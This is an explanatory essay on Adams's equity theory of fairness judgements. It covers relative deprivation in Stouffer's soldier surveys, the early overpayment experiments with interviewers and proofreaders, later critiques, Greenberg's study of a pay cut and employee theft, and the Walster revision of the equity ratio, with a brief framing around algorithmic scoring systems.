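# Equity theory and algorithmic scoring: how people judge fairness by comparing themselves with others

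## What does it mean to judge fairness by comparison?

Equity theory is a social psychology theory of how people decide whether an exchange is fair to them. J. Stacy Adams, a psychologist at General Electric, set it out in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity* (1963). It holds that people compare what they put into an exchange and get out of it with what somebody comparable puts in and gets. Whether someone finds a wage fair therefore depends on more than its size. A worker may be content with her pay until she learns what the person at the next bench earns. The theory describes how people judge fairness, and those judgements can be wrong, since people can feel cheated by a just arrangement or well treated by an unjust one.

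Part of the theory's background is a puzzling finding about American soldiers in the Second World War. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed hundreds of surveys of them for the US Army, and in 1949 he and his colleagues published an analysis as *The American Soldier*. One question, reproduced in Harvard Magazine's *Samuel Stouffer* (2019), asked whether "a soldier with ability has a good chance for promotion". Men in the Air Corps, the army's flying branch, gave more pessimistic answers than men in the Military Police, even though airmen were promoted much faster. Two years after joining, 47% of airmen had won a promotion, compared with 24% of military policemen, according to figures from Stouffer's book in Berger and Diekmann's conference slides *The Logic of Relative Frustration* (2011). The critique *Some Notes on the Study of the Promotion Finding* (1971) reports that, among promoted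 men with at most some high school education, 58% in the Military Police thought an able soldier's chances were very good, compared with only 30% in the Air Corps. Similarly, better-educated soldiers had better prospects than less-educated ones but rated them lower.

Later writers usually retell this as a finding about contentment, which is a little loose. The question was about an able man's chances of promotion, and according to the 1971 critique, morale in the Air Corps was among the highest in the army. Airmen doubted that ability led to promotion, and a doubt about whether people get what their ability should bring them is close to a judgement of fairness.

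### Relative deprivation

Stouffer's explanation was that soldiers judged their prospects against those of the men around them. In a group of 100 military policemen, a man without a promotion has 75 comrades in the same position and 24 who have moved ahead, so being passed over is normal. In a group of 100 airmen, a man without one has 52 comrades in the same position and 47 ahead of him, so he has more reason to ask what went wrong. Promoted men can make the same comparison. A promoted military policeman has risen above three quarters of his branch, while a promoted airman has done what nearly half of his branch did. This comparison is needed to explain the 58% and 30%, because those figures come from promoted men, who had no failure of their own to resent.

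Stouffer used the term "relative deprivation" for this discontent, which depends on what comparable people have rather than on how much one has. It therefore matters whom people compare themselves with. As Pettigrew (2015) recounts in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, military policemen compared themselves with other military policemen and rarely met airmen. Pettigrew also describes a second case from the same surveys, in which black soldiers in southern camps were more satisfied than those in northern camps, although the South of the 1940s was tightly segregated. Stouffer reasoned that the soldiers in the South compared themselves with the black civilians nearby rather than with black soldiers in the North, whom they could not see.

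Another possible explanation is that the airmen were comparing their careers with their own hopes. Recruits in a branch that promotes quickly come to expect promotion, and those who have to wait are disappointed. Berger and Diekmann (2015), in *The Logic of Relative Frustration*, distinguish frustration caused by a gap between a person's expectations and results from frustration caused by a gap between that person and others. In the army the two occurred together, because seeing others promoted also raised a man's hopes. But a recruit who expects quick advancement because of a recruiting poster can be disappointed without comparing himself with anyone else.

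The surveys cannot show which mechanism was at work, or whether either was, because nobody asked the soldiers if they felt deprived or if the army had disappointed a particular expectation. Adams points out in *Inequity in Social Exchange* (1965) that Stouffer's team brought in relative deprivation after the fact, to explain numbers that looked wrong. Experiments that Adams reviews provide better evidence. In 1956 Spector varied how likely people thought a promotion was and then withheld it from some of them. Among those denied the promotion, people who had expected it ended with lower morale and a lower opinion of the promotion system than people who had not.

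Thibaut's 1950 experiment came closer to studying injustice itself. He took groups of ten to twelve boys from camps and settlement houses around Boston, who already knew one another, and split each group into two teams with equal shares of popular boys. In one condition, the same team got the menial or dull part in all four games. The popular boys on that team turned away from their friends on the other team more than their less popular teammates did, and showed exceptional hostility towards the winners. Every boy on the team was treated the same way, but for the popular boys this treatment clashed with the status they were used to. Adams concluded that deprivation leads to anger through a sense of injustice.

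Current definitions include that step. For Pettigrew, relative deprivation requires that a person makes a comparison, concludes that they or their group are worse off, and sees the disadvantage as unfair and resents it. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues note in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* that people who think a disadvantage is deserved are unlikely to resent it. They pooled 210 studies with 186,073 respondents and found that measures of relative deprivation predicted attitudes and behaviour better when the measures included feelings about justice. They also cite a study in which employees of a manufacturing company drew up one pay plan they expected and another they thought just. The two plans differed significantly, so whether people get less than they expected is at best a rough measure of whether they feel unjustly treated.

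Nor is the army pattern a law that better chances breed discontent. The French sociologist Raymond Boudon worked out in the 1970s when they might. In Boudon's model, people choose whether to pay a fee and compete for a limited number of positions. Extra positions tempt extra competitors, and if the competitors multiply faster than the positions, so do the losers. Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli (2024), in *Does Improved Upward Social Mobility Foster Frustration and Conflict?*, give a worked case with groups of 20, where a winner gets $2, a loser $0.55 and anyone who stays out $1. With one position, the model predicts about three competitors and two losers. With seven positions, competing pays on average even if all 20 enter:

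(7/20 × $2) + (13/20 × $0.55) ≈ $1.06

That beats the certain dollar, so everyone should enter and 13 should lose. But when Berger and colleagues had 2,114 people play the game online, the share of losers fell as positions increased. Too many people competed when positions were scarce, and too few when they were plentiful. Losers became more frustrated and more hostile towards the others, but overall hostility did not rise as chances improved. Berger and Diekmann's earlier laboratory experiments gave mixed results. The share of losers stayed flat or rose slightly, though frustration increased on a measure that counted every comparison within the group. Comparison seems to hurt the person who comes off worse fairly reliably, but whether it makes a whole branch or society gloomier depends on the conditions.

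### Similar people, proportional rewards

Adams drew on two further ideas, one about whom people compare themselves with and one about what they expect to find. The first came from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. When they have no objective standard, they compare themselves with other people, and given a choice they pick someone close to themselves in ability or opinion. A runner can read her time off a stopwatch, but she needs other runners to know whether it is good, and a club runner learns little from comparing herself with an Olympic champion. Adams extended Festinger's hypothesis from opinions and abilities to wages. He assumed that people would usually choose a co-worker, remarking that a proper account "would take this paper too far afield".

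The second idea is a rule of proportion, which the sociologist George Homans published in 1961. Homans held that an exchange between two people is just when their profits are proportional to their investments. Profit means rewards minus costs, where a cost is anything given up or endured for the sake of the exchange, including risk and worry. Investments are the relevant things a person brings to it, such as skill, effort, training and experience. Adams writes the rule as an equation:

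(A's rewards − A's costs) / A's investments = (B's rewards − B's costs) / B's investments

Suppose Ruth and Daniel pack orders in the same warehouse. Ruth earns $900 a week but works nights, which she counts as a $100 burden. Daniel earns $600 and works days. If both rate Ruth's skill and experience at 4 units and Daniel's at 3, each makes a profit of $200 per unit, and neither has a complaint, even though Ruth earns 50% more. Nobody does this calculation at work, but it shows what the rule requires and why a lower wage need not feel unjust.

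Now Daniel gets a forklift licence and his pay goes up to $720. Ruth thinks the licence has nothing to do with packing, so by her count Daniel makes $240 per unit to her $200. She feels deprived although her own wages haven't changed. Daniel counts the licence as a fourth unit, which means he makes $180 to her $200, so he feels underpaid as well. Both have a grievance even though every figure on the payroll is correct. Adams called this the perennial dilemma of employers: people may disagree about what each of them brings, and even when they agree on that, they may disagree about how much each thing should count.

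### The terms, and two meanings of "equity"

Adams calls Homans's investments "inputs". An input is anything a person believes they contribute to an exchange and expects a return for, so the licence is an input for Daniel even if Ruth and the manager both think it irrelevant. Adams gives the example of bank clerks born in Paris who did the same work for the same wages as clerks from the provinces. The Parisians were dissatisfied because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. The bank knew where its clerks came from but saw no reason to pay for it.

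An outcome is anything a person receives from the exchange and values, such as Ruth's wages, her standing among the packers or a say in her shifts. Here too the recipient decides what counts, so an employee given an office carpet instead of a raise may place no value on the carpet. The person or group with whom someone compares inputs and outcomes is the referent, which Adams called "Other". Daniel is Ruth's referent, but she could also compare herself with packers at another firm, or with herself in the job she had last year. If the comparison seems unfair to her, she feels what Adams called inequity, which by his full definition includes getting too much as well as too little.

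Distributive justice is the fairness of who gets what. Here, it concerns whether Ruth's and Daniel's pay matches what each brings to the job. Procedural justice is the fairness of how the decision is made. Ruth might accept Daniel's raise and still object that the manager never told the other packers a licence would earn them one.

Perceived fairness is a person's own judgement that a decision or system is fair, and it may be mistaken. Adams gives the example that if people regard being male as a higher investment than being female, then by Homans's rule a woman who earns less than a man for the same work will not feel unjustly treated. The absence of that feeling does not show that her pay is just.

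Finally, outcome favourability is how good the result is for the person judging, whether or not it is fair. If a clerical error gives Ruth the raise meant for Daniel, the result is favourable to her but hard to defend, and she may well call it fair anyway. So when people who do well under a system rate it fairer than people who do badly, a researcher still has to find out whether they are judging the system's fairness or their own results.

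From here on, "equity" has Adams's psychological meaning, a felt match between contribution and return. In present-day policy, the word often means something else. A school district or health service that adopts an equity policy usually means to give more help to people who start with less, so that their results come closer to everyone else's. The two meanings can conflict. If the warehouse paid a supplement to packers with small children, many people would call that equitable in the policy sense, but a childless packer who sees parenthood as irrelevant to packing might feel inequity in Adams's sense.

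### Scoring systems

In the warehouse, Ruth can watch Daniel work, and she knows about the licence. Pay, credit and opportunity now often depend on scoring systems. These are procedures, usually automated, that turn data about a person into a number, rank, grade or price that affects how others treat that person. A credit score summarises someone's record of borrowing and repayment, and lenders use it to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. A ride-hailing company averages the stars passengers give a driver and may drop drivers whose average falls too low. An exam authority that cannot hold its exams may set grades by formula, for instance from a teacher's ranking of the pupils and the school's past results.

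Suppose the warehouse does the same, and a program sets each packer's weekly bonus from scanner data. Ruth's phone shows her a score of 71. She may not know which of her inputs went into it, whether 71 is high, or what Daniel got. Stouffer's soldiers could at least see who around them had been promoted. Ruth might stop comparing, guess Daniel's score, ask him, or compare herself with someone else or with her own score of 78 last week. How does a scoring system affect the comparisons people make, and the judgements of fairness they base on them?

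## What did Adams claim in 1963, and what did the first experiments show?

Ruth and Daniel could not agree whether a forklift licence should count towards a packer's pay. Adams analysed such disagreements by separating recognition from relevance. People recognise an attribute when they notice that somebody has it, and they find it relevant when they think it deserves a return in this particular exchange. An attribute becomes an input only if the person who has it both recognises it and finds it relevant, whatever anyone else thinks. The Parisian clerks and their bank disagreed only about relevance, but recognition can be missing too. If a clerk has never noticed that she is calm with angry customers, she expects nothing for it and it isn't one of her inputs, even if her manager privately values it.

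Employers may also feel that an exchange is unfair to the firm. In *Inequity in Social Exchange*, his longer 1965 chapter, Adams mentions the employer who would rather promote on merit but has to go by seniority.

Adams's 1963 list consists mostly of unsurprising inputs, such as education, skill, effort and experience, but it also includes age, sex, ethnic background and, in special cases, owning a car and the characteristics of one's spouse. It covers whatever people expected a return for, whether or not they deserved one. These expectations vary between societies. Adams contrasts American workers, who mostly believed that pay should follow effort, with the Japanese factory workers in a 1958 study by J. C. Abegglen. The Japanese workers' pay depended largely on age, education, length of service and family size, and a skilled man could earn less than a sweeper. They could still feel inequity,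 but over different things. Predicting a grievance from the theory therefore requires first finding out what the people concerned think counts.

### When a comparison feels wrong

The theory is a special case of Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. Festinger held that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict, and that the discomfort pushes them to change something. Adams applied this to exchanges between "Person", who makes the comparison, and "Other", whoever Person compares himself with. Inequity exists for Person when his inputs or outcomes, as he sees them, "stand psychologically in an obverse relation" to Other's. In other words, what Person sees of Other leads him to expect something of his own situation, and he finds the opposite. For example, if the man at the next bench works hard and earns well, a man who also works hard expects to earn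 well too.

A table in the 1963 paper rates the inequity Person feels as 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether inputs (such as effort) and outcomes (such as pay) are low or high. The ratings only rank the cases, so a 2 is worse than a 1 but not necessarily twice as bad.

| Person | Other: low effort, high pay | Other: high effort, low pay | Other: low effort, low pay | Other: high effort, high pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
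| Low effort, high pay | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| High effort, low pay | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Low effort, low pay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High effort, high pay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Inequity is greatest when the one who works harder is paid less, as when Person works hard for low pay and Other does little for high pay. If Other also works hard, only their pay differs, and the grade falls to 1. There is no inequity between someone who does little for low pay and someone who does a lot for high pay, because each person's pay matches their effort.

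The top left corner is more surprising, because two people who both do little and earn a lot feel no inequity as long as they compare themselves only with each other. An outsider might call them both overpaid. Likewise, two people who both work hard for poor pay have no complaint against each other, however badly their employer treats them. The result depends on the referent. If one of the well-paid pair starts comparing himself with a hard-working colleague on low pay, his inequity rises from 0 to 2, even though his own work and wages haven't changed.

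Adams thought people were less sensitive to being overpaid than to being underpaid, although the table grades the two the same. He reasoned that someone who gets somewhat too much can put it down to good fortune, so it probably takes a bigger mismatch to make them uneasy. The main support for this came from Elliott Jaques's study of pay differentials among British workers. Jaques found that workers paid 10% less than they considered equitable had an active sense of grievance and wanted to complain or change jobs. Those paid 10 to 15% more sensed that they were getting preferential treatment, and some covered their unease with bravado. But Jaques defined equitable pay quite differently from Adams, and Adams conceded that there was no direct, reliable evidence on the thresholds.

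### The ratio formula and the ledger clerks

The ratio formula now associated with equity theory doesn't appear in the 1963 paper. It comes from the 1965 chapter, where Adams says that equity exists when

Person's outcomes / Person's inputs = Other's outcomes / Other's inputs

and inequity exists when either side is larger. This is close to Homans's equation, except that costs no longer have a term of their own. Monotony or a tyrannical supervisor simply counts as a negative outcome. Each of the four quantities is a weighted sum, which means that Person adds up everything that seems relevant and counts each item as heavily as he thinks it matters. All four are Person's own estimates, including the two about Other.

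*Status Among Clerical Workers* (Homans, 1953) describes a real dispute that shows how this works, in a company division of 60 workers and supervisors. Homans spent a month getting to know them, observed them systematically for two weeks, and then interviewed each of them for an hour or two. Two groups of women worked in the same large room. The cash posters recorded customers' payments, walking from file to file all day to pull out cards. The ledger clerks dealt with address changes, wrong payments and telephone enquiries. The ledger clerks were older and more experienced, and cash posters were promoted to ledger clerk, but both groups earned the same weekly wage. Late in the day, the supervisor also sent the ledger clerks to help finish the posting.

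Suppose, with invented figures, that both groups earn $40 a week. A ledger clerk reckons that her more interesting work is worth another $3 to her and that having to help with the posting takes $3 away again, so her outcomes come to 40. She puts the posters' outcomes at 40 too. But she rates her own inputs at 21 units and theirs at 20, because of her experience and responsibility:

Ledger clerk: 40 / 21 ≈ 1.90

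Cash poster: 40 / 20 = 2.00

By her estimate, she needs another $2 a week to be even. *Social Behavior as Exchange* (Homans, 1958) describes workers who ask for roughly that amount. They say they should get "just a couple of dollars a week more" than another group to show that their work is more responsible. Two dollars would barely change how anyone lives, but it would mark the difference between the jobs.

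Homans counts responsibility as a cost, because it brings worry and pressure to avoid mistakes, while Adams counts it as an input. Both conclude that the clerks should earn more. The difference would matter for someone who enjoys responsibility, because it would not be a cost to her, but she could still expect a return for it as an input.

The clerks did little about it beyond a few complaints to their union representative, which had little effect. The division later voted to leave its independent union for the CIO, a national federation of unions, and Adams reports that Homans hinted the failure of these complaints may have been the reason. Homans recommended that pay differences follow the workers' own ranking of the jobs and that workers fill in only on jobs of higher status than their own. The case clearly shows that equal pay can feel unfair, but it is much less clear about how people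 respond.

### Eight ways out

The theory makes two general claims about what happens next. Inequity creates tension in proportion to its size, and the tension drives Person to reduce it. The ledger clerk's figures show where there is room for change, since moving any of the four quantities in the right direction would close the gap. Adams lists eight ways of reducing inequity:

1. Person can increase his own inputs. Someone who does less than a colleague on the same pay can work harder or get more training.
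2. He can decrease them. In practice this usually means less effort, because nobody can hand back an education or ten years' service. The paper predicts this for people whom firms hire into jobs below their qualifications.
3. He can increase his outcomes by getting a rise, a perk or more status. A grander title without more money may create a new mismatch, however.
4. He can decrease his outcomes. This seemed improbable, although some very rich people may give money away partly for this reason.
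5. He can leave, whether by resigning, transferring or staying at home. In a 1959 study by Martin Patchen, men who said their pay should be higher were absent more often than men who thought it fair, whatever they actually earned.
6. He can distort his own inputs or outcomes in his mind. It is hard to forget that one earns $500 a month, but one can dwell on the fact that it covers all the essentials, or that it will never buy a power cruiser.
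7. He can act on Other, by changing or distorting Other's inputs or outcomes or by forcing Other out. A poorly qualified man might try to get a better qualified colleague fired.
8. He can change his referent. A draughtsman who works harder and better than the man at the next board, for less money, can stop comparing himself with that man and pick someone closer to his own ability and pay.

Several of these can go wrong when two people compare themselves with each other. Suppose one takes it easy while the other works hard, and both earn the same high wage. If the first speeds up out of guilt while the second slows down out of resentment, they swap places. Private distortion causes a different problem. Once an overpaid man has convinced himself that he deserves his pay, his colleague can't negotiate with him because they no longer agree on the facts.

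The list of eight responses also makes the theory hard to refute, because almost anything an aggrieved person does will fit one of them, even doing nothing visible and quietly revising an opinion. In 1965 Adams tried to narrow this down with some rules about which responses people prefer. Other things being equal, they choose whatever brings the most valued outcomes and avoid inputs that take effort. They protect their self-esteem, so they would sooner revise their view of a colleague's work than of their own. They leave altogether only when the inequity is large and nothing else is available. Once they have settled on someone to compare themselves with, they strongly resist changing that referent, though a newcomer can choose more freely. Adams called these rules "admittedly, fairly crude", and the theory gives no way to tell which will prevail when two of them conflict.

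Thibaut's games with boys from Boston camps and settlement houses show several of these responses in a single afternoon. Adams revisited the games in 1965 and identified four. The boys on the badly treated team fought with their opponents, refused to play properly, withdrew or cried, and asked to swap roles. They began asking about halfway through the second game, when they realised that the arrangement was permanent. The report suggests, though not very clearly, that they withdrew more after the experimenter refused.

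### What happened at the checkout

The best field evidence that people reduce their effort comes from J. V. Clark's 1958 doctoral thesis on a chain of supermarkets. Each checkout had a cashier, or "ringer", and a "bundler" who packed the bags. Ringing paid better and was normally a permanent, full-time job, while bundlers were mostly part-timers and often teenagers. Everyone saw bundlers as working for ringers. At busy times the stores opened more checkouts and had to pair whoever was available, so a 21-year-old male college student could end up bagging for a 17-year-old high-school girl.

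Both sides told Clark that such pairings were wrong. The bundlers seem to have responded mainly by packing more slowly, and one young woman said she did so whenever she had to work for a ringer of lower social status. Feeling demeaned by working for a younger girl, or for an older woman with little schooling, is a good example of inequity in Adams's sense, but it is hardly evidence that the stores were treating the student unjustly.

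Clark then used an index called "social ease" to measure how far each store avoided these mismatches. It was based on how many of the possible pairs of part-timers had job status in line with their sex, age, education and seniority. Across eight stores, the ranking by social ease matched the ranking by labour efficiency almost perfectly. Of the two stores Clark studied most closely, the one with more inequity used 3.85 man-hours per $100 of sales, about 27% more than the 3.04 used by the other.

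That is a large effect to attribute to hurt pride, and eight stores is a small sample. A manager who plans badly might cause both awkward pairings and wasted hours. Adams emphasized that the less efficient store later lost many of its staff and then improved on both measures. This is better evidence than a single snapshot because it compares the store with itself. But the new staff may also have been faster for reasons unrelated to status, so Clark's figures fit the theory without ruling out many other explanations.

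### Four experiments with overpaid interviewers

Experiments can separate these explanations, because the experimenter decides who feels badly matched. Adams and W. B. Rosenbaum published the first in 1962. They hired 22 male students through a college employment office for what looked like a real interviewing job lasting several months, but it lasted only two and a half hours. The students asked members of the public simple questions, such as which of five cars they associated with a rising young executive, and every student was paid $3.50 an hour.

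Adams explains that this rate was high enough to seem excessive but could also pass as fair. Eleven of the students were told that they lacked the training and experience to deserve it. The other eleven were told that they were far better educated than census takers, and that education and intelligence were what mattered. The theory predicts that students who feel overpaid will try to contribute more. They could not gain experience in an afternoon, and their pay was fixed, so the obvious option was to do more interviews. The students who felt overpaid averaged .2694 interviews a minute, 42% more than the .1899 averaged by those who felt fairly paid, or about 16 an hour instead of 11.

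The first group may, however, have been afraid of losing the job. They had just heard their employer's low opinion of them, and working fast could improve it. A. J. Arrowood tested this in Minneapolis in a 1961 doctoral thesis, again with interviewers on $3.50 an hour who felt either overpaid or fairly paid. Some handed their work to the experimenter, while others posted it to New York in addressed envelopes, believing that the experimenter would never see it. If fear were the explanation, the difference between overpaid and fairly paid people should have disappeared among those who posted their work.

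When the experimenter would see the results, the overpaid interviewers had an average production score of 67.20, and the fairly paid ones 59.33. With the envelopes, when interviewers thought the experimenter wouldn't know how much they had done, the averages were 52.43 and 41.50. Both groups did less, but the overpaid interviewers still did more than the fairly paid ones, so fear of the employer cannot explain the whole effect. The work was not entirely private, though, because someone in New York would presumably open the envelopes.

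The third experiment, also by Adams and Rosenbaum, tested whether the effect of overpayment depends on how people are paid. Under equity theory, overpaid people should do more work than fairly paid people on an hourly wage, but less on piecework. Someone overpaid by the hour can restore fairness by doing more in each hour, while someone overpaid per interview makes the problem worse with every interview, because each one brings another excessive payment. If people simply respond to a generous employer by working harder, they should do so under both arrangements.

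The experiment had 36 participants, nine in each of four groups. Pieceworkers were paid 30 cents an interview. Adams reports that overpaid hourly workers completed .2723 interviews a minute, compared with .2275 for fairly paid hourly workers. Overpaid pieceworkers completed fewer than fairly paid ones, .1493 a minute compared with .1961. Eight of the nine overpaid hourly workers were above the median, and eight of the nine overpaid pieceworkers were below it.

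In the piecework experiment, at 30 cents a piece, the fairly paid group worked fast enough to earn about $3.53 an hour, almost exactly the hourly wage, while the overpaid group earned about $2.69. People who thought their rate was too high therefore earned less than people who thought the same rate was fair. Greed is a poor explanation for this result, and according to the 1965 chapter, participants in these experiments needed their earnings. Still, each group had only nine people, a small sample for such a surprising claim.

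The original explanation for the pieceworkers' slowness was that they held back to stop the inequity from growing. But they might have been doing each interview more carefully, which would raise their inputs and also slow them down. The questions in the third experiment were too simple to show any difference in quality, so Adams used open questions in the fourth, including whether a man who owns a shelter has the moral right to keep out people who have none, and why. He measured quality by the number of words the interviewer wrote down in answer to three such questions.

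Twenty-eight people took part, half of whom felt overpaid. The overpaid group recorded an average of 69.7 words per interview, compared with 45.3 for the fairly paid group. They also did fewer interviews, .0976 a minute compared with .1506. These results give some support to the second explanation. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 6.8 words a minute for both groups. By this rough measure, the overpaid interviewers wrote the same amount in the same time but put it into fewer interviews, and so earned less for it. That also restores the balance, though "increasing inputs" doesn't quite describe it.

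All four experiments made people feel overpaid by telling them they were unqualified. Later critics emphasized that this may affect people in ways other than changing how they see their pay. An experiment that Adams and Patricia Jacobsen published in 1964 partly addresses this problem. They hired students to proofread pages containing planted errors. They told one group that they were unqualified but would still get the standard 30 cents a page. They told a second group that they were unqualified and paid them 20 cents, and told a third that they were fully qualified and paid them 30.

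According to Adams, the unqualified students on full pay found more errors per page and finished fewer pages than the other two groups. The unqualified students on reduced pay worked like the qualified ones, so being told they were unqualified led students to take extra care only when they also received full pay. The overpaid students were so eager to find mistakes that several underlined correctly spelled words, such as "conceive".

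### Underpaid people and absent colleagues

These experiments all tested overpayment. Adams chose it because success there would be more striking, which is fair, since many theories predict that people will slack off when they feel cheated, but few predict that they will work harder or turn down money because they feel overpaid. However, people complain about pay mostly when they think it is too low, and the 1963 paper's only evidence on underpayment comes from the clerks and the checkouts.

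Adams had tried to make people feel underpaid in the laboratory in an unpublished 1961 study, but it failed at the pilot stage. Two people sat at a shared desk and prepared a payroll. The participant got $1.40 an hour for the harder part, looking up rates and hours in several tables. The other person, who was secretly working for the experimenter, got $2.10 an hour for adding up the results on a machine, and kept slightly ahead to make the work look easy. According to Adams, most participants in the pilot thought the arrangement was fair because they had decided that their partner was performing a "mathematical task".

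Adams presents this as a case of people distorting the referent's inputs, but admits that it is little better than an anecdote. The participants may equally have believed that adding was skilled work, in which case there was no inequity to reduce. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what they thought of adding machines beforehand. Either way, the expected resentment did not appear, even though this setting was the closest to what the theory describes, with a visible colleague, a known wage and an obviously easier job.

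Two other studies from 1964 involve people who got less than they should have. G. Leventhal and colleagues promised people $1.25 for tasting pleasant and unpleasant liquids, then told a third of them that they would get 60 cents. These tasters were less likely than those who got the full amount to say that such work should always be paid. They may have talked themselves into accepting the lower sum, or just learned not to expect much from experiments. K. E. Weick found that people rated a task more highly when an inconsiderate experimenter had lured them into doing it for no course credit than when they got the credit. Adams thought that those who got no credit had added the interest of the work as an outcome to make up for it. The results are suggestive, but Adams himself called the overall evidence for such distortion "not very impressive".

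The interviewing experiments also gave the students no particular colleague to compare themselves with. In the first experiment, the referent was trained interviewers in general, and the students never met one, watched one work or saw one's payslip. The groups differed in how they saw their own qualifications, and the experimenters assumed that the students had compared themselves with somebody else. The students might have had an experienced interviewer in mind, or only a vague sense of what an untrained student should earn, and they would have worked at the same speed either way.

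This did not worry Adams, because his theory allows people to compare themselves with their own past. His 1963 paper cites as support an experiment in which C. R. Day gave children between one and six M&Ms depending on how hard they pressed a plunger, and then 25 at a time however hard they pressed. A significant number began to press harder. On this reading, the children were comparing the 25 M&Ms with their own earlier trials. That may be right, but it means the early experiments are better evidence that people match their effort to some standard than that the standard comes from another person.

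The first experiments show even less about how people choose among Adams's eight ways of reducing inequity. The students could not change their pay rate, and the sessions lasted only about two hours, so they could change little except how much work they did and how carefully they did it. No one tested whether people switch to a more comfortable referent, or how long an overpaid person keeps up the extra effort.

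Adams closed the 1963 paper by calling for research into what guides people's choice of whom to compare themselves with. The question was still open in the 1965 chapter, where Adams accepts that the co-worker assumption, though plausible, needs checking. Adams also asks there why one man would compare himself with people of his own age and another with people who share his attitudes.

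## Which parts of the theory have been revised or given up?

Critics first attacked the theory's most surprising prediction, that people who feel overpaid will put more into their work. Adams had made students feel overpaid by telling them they were unqualified. The psychologist Robert Pritchard argued in a 1969 review that hearing this also threatens their self-esteem and may make them worry about keeping the job, so they have a reason to work harder whatever they earn.

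Arrowood's experiment with posted interviews had already counted against the idea that overpaid people work harder because they fear for their jobs. If wounded pride were the reason, Adams and Jacobsen's unqualified proofreaders should have been as careful on reduced pay as on full pay, but they were less careful. In 1970, however, I. R. Andrews and Enzo Valenzi asked people to imagine themselves in the place of Adams's overpaid students. Most talked about their image of themselves as workers, and none mentioned being overpaid, the feeling the experiments relied on. This is awkward for the theory but doesn't refute it, since people are not always good at predicting why they would work harder.

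In 1972 Pritchard, Marvin Dunnette and Dale Jorgenson ran a cleaner test, in which they overpaid men without insulting them. They hired the men for about a week's work in a company set up for the purpose, and found that overpayment had at most a weak effect on how much they did. In 1968 Edward Lawler and colleagues brought overpaid pieceworkers back for further sessions. The pieceworkers began slowly and carefully, as Adams would have predicted, but the difference faded over time, and they came to think of themselves as better qualified. In Adams's terms, they had raised their estimate of their own inputs, which is easier than continuing to turn down money.

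The best evidence for an overpayment effect comes from a study at an insurance company that was refurbishing its offices. Jerald Greenberg, a management researcher, arranged for employees to move temporarily into the offices of colleagues of higher, lower or equal status, and published the results in 1988. Employees in higher-status offices did more work than those in offices of equal status, while those in lower-status offices did less, and the changes were larger when the gap in status was larger. Nobody had told these employees that they were unqualified. However, the moves were short, and the higher-status offices may have been easier to work in.

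Outside work, overpayment seems to trouble people even less. Newcastle University's online review of equity theory describes a 2018 study of couples in which partners who got too little out of the relationship were distressed, while those who got too much were not. Achieving the Dream's textbook chapter *Process-Based Theories* concludes that research does not support Adams's prediction that overpaid people work harder. That goes slightly too far, given the insurance office study, but an employer who pays above the going rate in the hope that guilt will raise output will probably be disappointed. The theory as a whole has better support than this prediction. Miner's *Equity Theory* gives the theory four stars and reports uniformly positive results from meta-analyses, which pool many studies.

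### A pay cut and the missing stock

Adams had almost no direct evidence on underpayment. The best-known study since then is *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990). Greenberg studied a manufacturer of small mechanical parts that lost two large contracts and, to avoid layoffs, cut everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants in the American Midwest. A third plant, unaffected by the lost contracts, kept its normal pay.

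Greenberg randomly chose which of the two plants would get a proper explanation of the pay cut. At that plant, the company president held a meeting of about 90 minutes, showed charts of the firm's cash flow, said repeatedly that he regretted the cut and told the workers that it applied to him too. At the other plant, a vice president spent about 15 minutes announcing the cut, offered to take one or two questions and said he had a plane to catch.

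Company staff measured theft each week as the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock that had gone missing without a known reason. During the pay cut, theft averaged 8.9% at the plant with the short announcement, 5.7% at the plant with the long one, and 3.7% at the plant where pay had not changed. Theft did not differ significantly among the three plants before or after the cut. Of the 52 people still employed at the plant with the short announcement, 12 resigned during the cut, compared with one at the other two plants combined.

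The workers' ratings partly fit this. At the plant with the short announcement, their ratings of how fair their pay was fell from about 57 to 40, on a scale from 20 to 90, and then recovered. At the plant with the long explanation, the ratings barely changed, from 61 to 60, yet theft rose there too. If people steal only because they feel underpaid, workers who felt no worse about their pay should not have stolen more. Perhaps some of them needed the money, or had a grievance that the president's manner made hard to admit on the questionnaire.

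The study has other limitations, most of which Greenberg acknowledges. It covered only three plants, so some unknown difference between them might explain the results. The long meeting combined more information, more sympathy and a more senior speaker, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. The company recorded missing stock only for whole plants, so nobody can tell whether the people who felt cheated were the ones who stole. Those who stole may also have done it to hurt the company rather than to have the stock. A later experiment by Greenberg does support the role of explanation. According to 1Cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*, students who heard only a curt explanation of their pay rate overpaid themselves more often than students who heard a full one.

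Even with these gaps, this is much stronger evidence than anything on overpayment, because the workers had real jobs and lived with the cut for ten weeks. It is less clear that they were comparing themselves with other people. Everyone at the two plants took the same cut, so the obvious comparison was with their own pay before it.

An experiment by Scott Rick, Leslie John and George Loewenstein, described in *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* from the employers' association CBIA, comes closer to a social comparison. Participants received either 5 or 25 cents for each correct answer they reported, so they could cheat by reporting too many. When everyone knew both rates, the people paid 5 cents cheated more often, even though cheating earned five times as much at the higher rate.

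### When somebody's input is harm

Adams's ratio of outcomes to inputs also gives absurd results when either can be negative. This problem mattered little for wages but became serious in 1973, when the social psychologists Elaine Walster, Ellen Berscheid and G. William Walster extended equity theory to relationships of all kinds. These included relationships between people who do harm and their victims, in which the harm counts as a negative input.

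Suppose one person contributes 5 to a relationship and loses 10 by it, while another does harm worth 5 and gains 10. Both have a ratio of −2, so by Adams's equation they have nothing to complain of, although one is a victim and the other has profited from wrongdoing. Walster and her colleagues proposed to subtract inputs (I) from outcomes (O) first, and then divide by the size of the inputs, ignoring their sign:

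(O − I) / |I|

| | Input | Outcome | Adams's ratio | Walster formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes and loses | 5 | −10 | −2 | −3 |
| Does harm and gains | −5 | 10 | −2 | 3 |

The new formula separates the two. When inputs are positive, it also agrees with Adams's, because (O − I)/I equals O/I − 1, and subtracting one from both sides of his equation doesn't change whether they are equal.

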